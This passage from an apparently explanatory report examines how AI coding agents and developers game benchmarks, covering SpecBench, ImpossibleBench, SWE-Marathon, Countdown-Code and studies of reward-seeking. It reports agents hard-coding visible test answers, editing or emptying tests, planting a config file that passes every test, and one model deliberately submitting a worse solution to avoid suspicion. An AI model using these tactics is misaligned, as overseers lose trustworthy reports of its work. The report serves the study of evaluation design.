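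OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning method had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in that benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Engineers had identified 34.1% as broken, and an automated review had identified 27.4%.

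By then the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, which is surprisingly high for a test with so many broken tasks. By the engineers' count, 9.4% of all tasks were broken mainly because their tests were too lenient. Another 24.7% were broken in other ways, and most of these had tests or descriptions that should have made an honest solution fail. A model that failed all of that 24.7% could score at most 75.3%, so the best model must have passed some of them. It could have guessed unstated requirements, remembered the fix or looked it up, as Cursor found Claude Opus 4.8 doing on this benchmark.

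### Hidden answers in the PetFinder contest

People can also collect answers before a test and build them into a submission. In a Kaggle contest, teams had to predict how quickly pets listed on PetFinder.my would be adopted. In January 2020, Vice reported that Kaggle had disqualified the winning team for fraudulently obtaining test data and concealing it.

The team, Bestpetting, had collected information from PetFinder's website about which animals in the hidden test set had found homes. According to DataRobot, the team then encoded the answers in what looked like a random identifier for each row. It also limited how often its program used the answers, to keep the program's accuracy believable. Another Kaggle user, Benjamin Minixhofer, worked out the method.

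Kaggle's hidden test set offered no protection because the answers were available elsewhere. Comparing public and private scores would not necessarily have exposed the team either, since the team could raise both equally. The submission's code was better evidence of cheating than its score, because there is no legitimate reason for a program to extract information from random identifiers.

### Private variants and practice on Chatbot Arena

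Chatbot Arena has no answer key to memorize. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models respond, and the user votes for the better response. The site converts the votes into a score for each model, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests. Singh and colleagues found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google.

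Choosing the version with the highest score introduces a bias even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose N versions have the same true score, and each measured score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The expected highest score is then above the true score by σ times a number that depends only on N. That number is 1/√π, or about 0.56, for two versions, and it grows slowly as N increases.

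| Versions tested | Expected gain | If σ = 11 | If σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 25 | 11 |

An error of 11 points is roughly consistent with an experiment in which Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, the company that runs the Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores had overlapping error margins and did not differ meaningfully. This is correct, but choosing the highest-scoring submission exploits this kind of random difference.

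The size of the bias is also disputed. Simulations by Singh and colleagues showed a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. LMArena's simulation, based on real Arena data, produced only 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the critics' simulation combined luck with real differences in quality. The formula supports this objection, because gains of 100 and 50 points from equally good versions would require errors of about 65 and 27 points, much larger than those in the experiment with identical copies.

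LMArena also says that the bias disappears as new votes arrive, and it promised to label some scores "provisional" until a model had received 2,000 votes after its release. This may not be enough if the earlier votes still count. A model with 3,000 votes from before its release and 2,000 from after would still have three-fifths of the bias, or about 7 of the 11 points.

Real differences between versions may matter more than luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model that had both looked good in internal tests, and the versions scored 1,059 and 1,097. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job, but the version that wins the most votes is not necessarily the best for other purposes. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was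 customized for human preference. Willison criticized LMArena's first reply for not addressing the incentive to test dozens of versions and publish only the best.

Companies also receive prompts from the Arena and can train on them. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts on which another language model judges the responses, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

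| Arena share of training data | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge did not improve. LMArena objects that this result comes from ArenaHard, a fixed test with an automated judge, so it does not show a 112% gain on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings closely match the Arena's, but a match across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts.

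The experiment also can't separate practice from gaming. A model trained on Arena prompts may have become better at answering the kinds of questions Arena users ask. MMLU would not detect this, because it tests something else. The higher score would then accurately predict results on new Arena prompts, but it would be a poor guide to how much the model had improved in general.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

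A model that tries to please its grader behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader. It calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on those beliefs.

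Simply telling a model what the grader preferred did not work well, because models sometimes recognized the test. One decided to follow the users' preferences because it expected the graders to reward that. The researchers therefore instilled the beliefs through further training:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
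2. A language model expanded each side of the description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents described the preferences but never showed an AI acting on them.
3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behavior.

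The opposing preferences were necessary because, in early trials with only one authority, models often assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing. The main experiments used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. If a model uses single quotes 80% of the time when the grader prefers them and users prefer double quotes, but 30% of the time when the preferences are reversed, the gap in favor of the grader is 50 percentage points.

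Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four *checkpoints*, versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and smaller and less consistent on the other two.

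A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
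|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. An evaluator that openly rewarded honesty would therefore have scored it very highly. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

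The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. For one choice of programming style, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention editing tests. So training that had rewarded tampering also made the models more responsive to information about a grader's preferences, which they could use without changing any files.

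The evidence on later training stages comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers supplied the beliefs, so the experiments show how strongly models act on such beliefs, not how accurate their usual beliefs are or how many points models gain by acting on them.

A model's knowledge of the grader carries over to new test questions, so detecting this kind of gaming requires using a different grader or changing what the model believes about the current one.

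A model can also deliberately lower its score because it believes someone may examine it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct labels for a task. It deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", much as Bestpetting had limited its accuracy in the PetFinder contest.

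## Measuring overfitting to visible tests

Programmers run tests while they work, so developers usually let a coding agent see and run some of the tests for its task. These *visible tests* help an honest agent find its mistakes, but an agent can also read them to learn which outputs will pass. Researchers measure how far the score on visible tests overstates a program's quality by keeping back *held-out tests* of the same task and comparing the two pass rates.

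### Why a wrong program can pass every test

A test specifies a program's output for one input and leaves its behavior on all others open. For example, a function that reads three bits and returns one bit has 8 possible inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. Three tests with different inputs specify three outputs, which leaves 2⁵ = 32 functions that pass, and 31 of them are wrong. Most real programs accept an unlimited number of inputs, so infinitely many wrong programs pass any finite set of tests.

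Suppose an agent must write a function that sorts a list of numbers, and it can see three tests. It could submit this:

```
def sort(xs):
    answers = {(3, 2, 1): [1, 2, 3], (5, 4): [4, 5], (7,): [7]}
    return answers.get(tuple(xs), xs)
```

The function looks up the three visible inputs and returns any other list unchanged. A second agent might submit a function that reverses the list.

| Test | Input | Correct output | Lookup table | Reversal |
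|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | [3, 2, 1] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] |
| Visible | [5, 4] | [4, 5] | [4, 5] | [4, 5] |
| Visible | [7] | [7] | [7] | [7] |
| Held-out | [2, 3, 1] | [1, 2, 3] | [2, 3, 1] | [1, 3, 2] |

Both functions pass 100% of the visible tests and fail the held-out test. The lookup table is special-casing, and it needs a new entry for every test, so the description-length bound does not guarantee that it generalizes. Reversal is a general rule that an agent could write without copying anything, and it happens to pass the visible tests because no visible list has a smaller number before a larger one.

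The result also depends on which held-out test is used. The list [9, 8] would expose the lookup table but not the reversal, and [1, 2] would do the opposite.

### Early evidence from automated program repair

Researchers in automated program repair ran into this problem years before AI coding agents. Their tools take a program with a bug and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, and try edits until every test passes. One well-known tool, GenProg, evolves a population of edits and favors those that pass more tests. It uses only the test results and doesn't interpret the tests themselves.

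*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes GenProg's attempt to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list. This left the tests intact, whereas an evolved program in a different experiment tampered with its evaluation by deleting the files that held the target outputs.

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) checked the published results of three repair tools.

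| Tool | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a patch that gave correct output on the tests | Defects with a correct patch | Share of test-passing repairs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 | 89% |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 | 80% |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 89% |

More than half of the reported repairs did not give the right output on the test inputs. Some test scripts checked only that the program finished without an error code. Most of the remaining patches removed the code causing trouble. Of GenProg's 110 test-passing patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality, and some of the deletions created security holes. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality. It found test-passing patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, at least as many of each as any of the other tools.

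*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) quotes a higher error rate of 92% to 98% from this study. That range apparently counts every defect the tools attempted, including those for which they found no patch that passed the tests.

Better tests did not make GenProg better at repair. When Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again on those defects, it produced no patches. One likely reason is that the edits GenProg can make rarely include a correct fix.

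In the same year, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, measured the gap with two independent sets of tests. The researchers collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs from a university programming course. The instructor wrote one set of tests from the assignments, and the researchers generated the other, mostly automatically, to exercise every branch of a correct solution. When GenProg used the instructor's tests, the median patch that passed all of them passed 75% of the other set.

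One student's program was supposed to return the median of three numbers. It passed five of the six generated tests and six of the instructor's seven. Given the generated tests, GenProg produced a patch that made the program return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. Only one generated test had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number was the median. The patched program passed all six generated tests but only five of the instructor's seven, one fewer than before.

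The students also overfitted, and not significantly less than the tools. They had seen only how many of the instructor's tests they passed, so they could not have copied expected outputs from the tests. Their gap probably came mostly from ordinary mistakes.

A later study of four repair tools, *High-Quality Automated Program Repair* (2021), found that only 13.8% to 41.6% of patches passed a complete independent set of tests. Smith and colleagues found that patches overfitted less when the tool had more of the tests, but the later study found that larger test sets improved patches only very slightly.

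### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-suite method to AI agents that build whole systems. The reference solutions for its 30 tasks range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. The agent receives a written specification, starter code and visible tests that check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine those features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out query may require all three. Tasks average 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones, and each reference solution passes all of its task's tests.

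The measure is

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Zhao and colleagues call this the "reward hacking gap". They argue that a genuine solution should pass both the visible and held-out tests, because the specification already requires every combination in the held-out tests. But combining features is harder than implementing them one by one, so an agent that honestly tries to build a genuine solution may still pass the visible tests and fail the held-out ones.

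The results by model make this objection hard to dismiss. Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, but weaker models (as ranked by MMLU, a general-knowledge test) passed fewer held-out tests and so had larger gaps. Weaker models may also cheat more, since an agent that can't do the task has more reason to look for a shortcut. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the gap alone.

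Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It was developed without SpecBench, using a different set of more than 900 test programs. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted instead of reporting an error, such as a call with too many arguments. Its developers' tests had not covered invalid programs. None of the gap can come from gaming SpecBench's visible tests, because nobody had fitted the compiler to them. The median gap for autonomous agents on the same task was 55 points, but their compilers were probably worse in general.

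Whatever its cause, the gap is a fair estimate of how far the visible score overstates performance on the held-out tests. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because hiding the tests prevents copying but does not make an agent more capable.

Zhao and colleagues read samples of the code and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had built each feature as a separate piece that could not share information with the others. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table.

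The clearest exploit was a 2,900-line "compiler" by OpenAI's Codex agent. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and stored the results. Its "compiler" then hashed each input, looked up the stored output and wrote code that printed it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Codex gamed the tests through read access alone, and it needed only the test inputs because GCC supplied the answers.

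Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program managing the run discarded it because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests.

### Search method, code size and extra tests

That search program, AIDE, explores several branches and keeps developing the version with the best visible score. Zhao and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods. Linear repeatedly improves one version and submits the final result. Autoresearch also works on one version at a time but keeps the best one so far.

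No method was consistently better. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three methods, so a leading model did not prevent large gaps. Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch and its best held-out score with AIDE, while OpenCode, an agent running several other models, had its largest gap with AIDE. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the typical gap grew in later steps with AIDE and Linear.

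Larger tasks had larger gaps. The often-quoted growth of about 27 or 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size is for the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Code size here means the length of the reference solution, not of the agent's program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The fit is loose, with size accounting for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Larger systems are also harder to build, so this trend is ambiguous in the same way as the trend by model.

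Showing the agents more tests had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. That task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth 9 points. On the C compiler task the gap rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely moved. Extra tests seem to help when an agent can do the work but lacks information about what is missing. This is consistent with the GenProg results, where stronger tests could not help the program find fixes it was unable to make.

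### How Countdown-Code separates gaming from mistakes

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) state in *Countdown-Code* that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones does not by itself prove reward hacking, so they also check the code. A language model, GPT-5-nano, receives each solution with both sets of tests. It flags solutions that copy specific values from the visible tests, or that return fixed values that pass those tests but would not work in general. The reported rate is the share flagged among solutions that pass the visible tests. Including solutions that fail them would make a model that failed everything look perfectly honest.

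One flagged solution was supposed to find the largest divisor of n that is smaller than n. The visible tests used 3 and 7, which are both prime, so the answer was 1 each time. The model wrote a function that always returned 1 and noted in a comment that this would make the test pass. Khalifa and colleagues count another solution as an honest mistake. Its function had to add up time intervals but handled overlapping ones incorrectly, and none of the visible tests contained an overlap. By this standard, the lookup table in the sorting example is gaming and the reversal is probably a mistake.

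The monitor agreed fairly well with human reviewers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. But the method depends on visible signs in the code, so a model that disguised its copied values could escape detection. ImpossibleBench avoids this problem by using tests that no honest solution can pass.

Khalifa and colleagues also studied how models learn to cheat. Their training task was an arithmetic game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model returned two files, its solution and the test, and could edit both, so cheating meant changing the test or the problem, not just reading them.

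The researchers first trained eight small open models by reinforcement learning alone, and two learned to cheat. They then tried training models on examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. They had kept only the examples that passed the test, but about 1.2% of those passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, cheated on 96% of problems after this combined training. When the researchers removed the cheating examples first, its cheating rate stayed near zero. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even when the cheating examples were included.

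The trained models also gamed ordinary programming problems more often. On HumanEval, the monitor flagged these shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests:

| Model | Before training | After training on the arithmetic game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

On harder LeetCode problems, the rates after training were 10% and 14%. The models had learned to cheat by editing, but on these problems they mostly hard-coded answers from the visible tests. Højmark and colleagues similarly found that models trained to edit tests also responded more to information about a grader's preferences. A protection that only blocks edits could therefore leave much of the learned behavior in place.

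There are two reasons for caution. The HumanEval prompt told the models that their grade depended only on passing the test, which may have encouraged shortcuts. Also, when Khalifa and colleagues penalized cheating during training, the HumanEval rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 38% to 15%, still well above the original 3%. Some of the increase may therefore have come from other effects of the training or from cheating that the penalty failed to remove.

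### Failed exploits in SWE-Marathon

Hidden checks can also prevent a cheating agent from earning any reward. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 software projects with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. Most projects came with visible tests, and stricter hidden checks determined the final score. The researchers used a language model to review all 1,300 runs for signs of cheating. The agent took at least one step toward an exploit in 13.8% of runs and submitted one in 10.2% (132 runs), none of which earned any reward.

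The rate of submitted exploits varied by model, from 26% for GPT-5.5 and 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0% for MiniMax M2.7.

Attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. These exploits failed, and one good enough to get past the checks might have used more.

Desai and colleagues do not divide the attempts into reading and tampering, but their descriptions allow a rough division by method.

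| Project | What the agent tried | Type |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Produced the expected outputs of visible tests without implementing the features | Read-only |
| WebAssembly interpreter | Rejected exactly the programs that the tests listed as invalid | Read-only |
| Text-embedding evaluation | Tried to recover reference answers from a file of their hashes | Read-only |
| Graphics-processor kernel | Returned stored results instead of calculating them | Read-only if the agent learned from the evaluator that inputs would repeat |
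| Decompression program | Passed the work to a forbidden library | Neither |
| Kubernetes rewrite | Emptied test files and added 3,005 dummy tests, or replaced the build tool | Tampering |
| Next.js rewrite | Substituted a fake test reporter | Tampering |

A passing score in the Kubernetes project required at least 3,000 successful tests. The agent apparently used its knowledge of this rule to plan its tampering, and it probably chose the number of dummy tests deliberately.

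Checks on the test files and build tools caught the tampering in the Kubernetes project, but such checks would have missed the WebAssembly exploit, which changed only the agent's own program. The exploit failed because the scoring system rebuilt its tests from the specification, so the answers copied from the visible tests no longer matched.

The result of zero successes covers only exploits that the reviewing model recognized. Desai and colleagues warn that an agent could fit its program to the visible tests without leaving a sign in the record, and their audit does not measure how often this happened.

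## Comparing read-only access with edit access

In SWE-Marathon, agents tried both reading and tampering, and hidden checks defeated both. Against a weaker evaluator, an agent that can edit the scorer can always award itself the top score. With read-only access, the score an agent can reach depends on what the evaluator contains.

| Evaluator | What reading reveals | Best score by reading, with no ability | Best score by editing |
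|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | The answers | 100% | 100% |
| Sound checker of the work itself | The conditions a solution must meet | No better than without reading | 100% |
| Flawed checker | The flaw | Up to 100% | 100% |
| Items drawn after submission | Earlier items | Close to guessing | 100% |

### Evaluators that store answers

On a yes/no test, a reader who finds a share f of the answers and guesses the rest scores on average

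½ + f/2

Read access to half of the labels gives a score of 75%. Access to all of them gives 100%, so edit access could not raise the score further. Codex came close to 100% in SpecBench, where its lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests.

Wang and colleagues found that NetArena, a benchmark on managing computer networks, can be gamed with either kind of access. One part of its public repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers, so a program can get full marks on them by looking up each question and repeating the stored answer. NetArena's evaluator also executes text that the agent supplies, and an exploit of that weakness passed nearly every task.

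On eight of the ten benchmarks in that audit, including NetArena, the main exploit interfered with the scoring. A single exploit of this kind often works on every task at once, while copying requires a separate answer for each task. Editing can therefore be more convenient than reading, even where it earns no more points.

### Checkers that contain no answers

Some evaluators check the work itself. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. The checker confirms that both submitted numbers are whole numbers greater than 1 and that their product is 8,051. An agent that reads this code learns nothing beyond the task description and must still find 83 and 97.

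Running the factorization checker many times doesn't leak the answer either, because the checker stores no secret. An agent that tries one number after another until a pair passes has factored 8,051 slowly but without cheating. On the test of 1,000 yes/no items, by contrast, every score depends on the stored secret labels, so an agent can work out all the labels from about 200 exact scores.

A proof checker such as Lean takes a mathematical statement and a proposed proof, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed, public rules. Knowing the rules helps someone write a proof in the right form, but they still have to find the argument.

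A sound checker verifies that a solution is correct, but not how the agent got it. Whoever set the factorization task probably multiplied 83 by 97 to get 8,051, and may have left both numbers in a file. Reading the checker is harmless in this case, but an agent that can read the rest of the disk could copy the two numbers and pass without factoring anything.

If the checker mistakenly allows 1 as a factor, anyone who reads the code can see that 1 and 8,051 will pass. The same trick works for every other number, so knowing this flaw is more useful than having an answer key, which doesn't help with new items.

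Real checkers have similar flaws. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's invented metrics passed because the submission checker never loaded the trained model. On many WebArena tasks, the scorer only checks whether the stored answer appears in the reply. Wang and colleagues show that one fixed reply, which lists the numbers from 0 to 999 and a few words such as "yes" and "no", passes every such task whose answer is on the list. Writing that reply requires knowing the matching rule, but not the answers.

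The code around a sound checker can also have flaws. Lean has a placeholder for missing steps that produces a warning instead of an error, so a harness that looks only for errors would accept an unfinished proof.

NIST says that scoring functions must "resist gaming or subversion". A sound checker resists gaming by someone who can only read it, but someone with edit access can still subvert it by making it accept everything.

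### Items drawn after submission

An evaluator can also wait until the optimizer has submitted its program and then draw the test items at random from a pool. If the pool has P items and the optimizer has read m of them, it has the answers to a share m/P of the drawn items on average, so m/P replaces f in the formula above. A lookup table of 1,000 items scores 50.5% on average with a pool of 100,000, but still scores 100% with a pool of the same 1,000 items. Drawing items late therefore helps only if the pool is much larger than the part the optimizer has read.

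A program that generates items can make the pool practically unlimited. However, such programs usually start from a *seed*, a number that determines everything they produce. If the seed is fixed in the code, a reader can run the generator and see the items before submitting.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long had a standard, now known as *Kerckhoffs's principle*, for systems that an opponent may read. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the *key*, a short piece of information that its users can easily change, needs to stay secret.

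Applied to evaluators, the principle means that an optimizer should gain no advantage even if it can read everything except a small, replaceable secret. The factorization checker meets this standard without a secret. A generator of fresh items meets it if nobody can learn or guess the seed before submission.

A fixed test set with hidden labels can meet the standard only if the labels count as the key. They make a poor key because every reported score reveals something about them, and replacing them means writing new questions. A flawed checker does not meet the standard. Hiding its code may delay an exploit, but an optimizer can still find the flaw by trial and error, and outsiders who might have reported the flaw can't see it.

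Kerckhoffs's principle covers only attackers who can read a system, not those who can change it. Someone who can rewrite the scorer can get a high score without knowing the answers, just as someone who can rebuild a cipher machine doesn't need the key.

### Tests that contradict the task

Programming benchmarks usually rely on stored tests, so an agent with full access can choose between reading them and editing them. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models do either when honest work cannot succeed. They changed the tests of existing tasks so that the tests contradict the written description, in two ways:

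- The *one-off* version changes one expected output. A test that required f(2) to equal 4 now requires 5.
- The *conflicting* version keeps the original test and adds the contradictory one, so that f(2) must equal both 4 and 5.

The agents had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a faulty test. Any agent whose solution passes has therefore broken the instructions, so the pass rate serves as the cheating rate.

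Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, wrote the changes to the tests. For tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the researchers ran the changed tests on the original human fix and on the untouched code, and discarded a change if either the fix or the untouched code passed. This check removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, and left 349 tasks in each version. Another 103 tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and did not go through this check. Agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten submissions, with feedback on failed tests.

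| Model | One-off SWE-bench | Conflicting SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 50% |
| o3 | 39% | 49% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on 70% of tasks in the one-off version, and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated on 48%. Rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of one-off tasks.

Zhong and colleagues sorted the successful cheats into four methods.

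| Method | Example | Changes the test files? |
|---|---|---|
| Modifying tests | Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a test's condition | Yes |
| Special-casing | GPT-4.1 returned a fixed string when the code received the exact name used in the test | No |
| Recording state | Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted calls and gave a different answer on the second one | No |
| Overloading comparison | GPT-5 returned an object that compares as equal to any string | No |

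In the conference version of *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 faced a test that required one error code to equal two different strings. It identified the contradiction, noted that it must not modify the tests, and submitted an honest solution, which scored zero. After five failed submissions, it exploited the test by writing an object that equals any string. Across all models, allowing several submissions raised honest performance on the original tasks from 80% to 83% and cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

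The one-off version is easier to cheat on by reading than the conflicting version, because a lookup table is enough to pass it. The conflicting version requires two different outputs for the same input, so a plain lookup table fails. The agent has to edit the tests, keep track of earlier calls, or change how comparison works.

This may explain why GPT-5's rate fell by 22 points between the versions, since OpenAI's models mostly special-cased on the one-off tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly edited the tests, which is equally easy in both versions, and its rate fell by only 4 points. But o3's rate rose by 10 points, so other factors must also matter.

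### Full, read-only and hidden tests

Zhong and colleagues then varied the agents' access to the SWE-bench tests. In the read-only condition, they restored any changed test files before scoring.

| Access to tests | Cheating | Performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | Common | High |
| Read-only | Lower, but special-casing and overloading remain possible | High |
| Hidden | Near zero | Lower |

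The write lock helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, because editing the tests was nearly the only way they cheated. On the conflicting tasks, editing made up more than 79% of the cheats by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their cheats, so the three methods that don't edit the tests made up more than 42%.

These shares give a rough estimate of how much a write lock could reduce cheating. If models that can't edit the tests fail the task instead of cheating another way, Opus 4.1's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks would drop from 50% to below 11%. GPT-5's would drop from 54% to no lower than about 22%, and o3's from 49% to no lower than about 20%. The true rates could be higher for all three, because a model that finds the tests locked may try another method. The estimate is also rough because the shares combine results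 from two agent set-ups and a language model did the sorting.

Hiding the tests removed the information needed to special-case them. Most of the few solutions that still passed seem to have been general enough to handle unexpected tests. Hiding the tests also lowered performance on the original tasks, probably in part because some SWE-bench tests require details that the task description leaves out.

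A model's instructions affect whether it cheats in the ways its access allows. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, though o3 still cheated on 33%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, an option to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The rates in the tables above come from particular instructions and from tasks designed to be impossible, so they do not estimate how often these models cheat in ordinary work.

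### Locking one route at a time

Atinafu and Cohen tested defenses against reading and editing separately. Their agents had to improve machine-learning models for three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying CIFAR-10 images, and judging the sentiment of sentences. One defense scored the result with a clean copy of the evaluation code, and another blocked access to test data during training. They first ran scripted attacks that always tried both reading and editing, with 120 runs per condition for each of two language models.

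| Defense | Editing the evaluator succeeded | Reading test data succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Clean scoring code | 0% | 100% |
| No access to test data in training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Each defense alone left the other route completely open, which follows almost directly from what each one blocks. The language model made no difference because the attacks were scripted. The experiment mainly confirms that the defenses worked as intended.

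By contrast, agents without a script, told only to improve the metric, tried to alter the evaluation in about half of the runs. The log recorded no attempt to read test data during training. Where the scoring code was unprotected, the attempts succeeded, and the reported metric was often well above the true one. With clean scoring code, no tampering succeeded.

These results don't establish that agents prefer editing to reading. The two language models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (7 billion), were tiny by current standards. Larger models do read answers when they can, as Jain found with Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The log could also miss reads by separate processes that the training code started.

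The figure of one half is also less informative than it looks because it combines two agent designs, each of which supplied half of the runs. Both designs could have tampered half the time, or one could have always tampered and the other never. In that second case, the result would be better evidence about one design than about language models in general. The count also includes any change to the evaluation script, so some of the attempts may have been clumsy edits by a weak model rather than efforts to cheat.

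### Submissions that change how the tests run

File permissions do not always separate reading from editing. SWE-bench runs the submitted code and the tests in the same container. Before scoring, it restores the known test files but leaves any new files the agent added. The testing software loads certain configuration files automatically, and Wang and colleagues wrote a nine-line configuration file that changes every test result to a pass. It worked on nearly every task without changing the test files.

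An agent that submits code to change the evaluator's output is tampering under the definitions used here, even if it has no permission to edit the tests. Every programming benchmark lets the agent submit code, and when that code runs in the same process as the tests, the agent can effectively edit them.

GPT-5's object that equals any string is closer to the borderline. Like the configuration file, it makes an unedited test give the wrong result, but only when the test examines that object. One way to separate the cases is to check whether the exploit would change the result of a test that never uses the submitted code. The configuration file would, so that exploit is tampering, while GPT-5's object would not and so counts as read-only gaming.

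Both exploits fail if the submission runs in a separate process and returns only plain text or numbers for the evaluator to compare. A lookup table would still pass, because its outputs are ordinary values that match the stored ones.

### Reading and editing when honest work is possible

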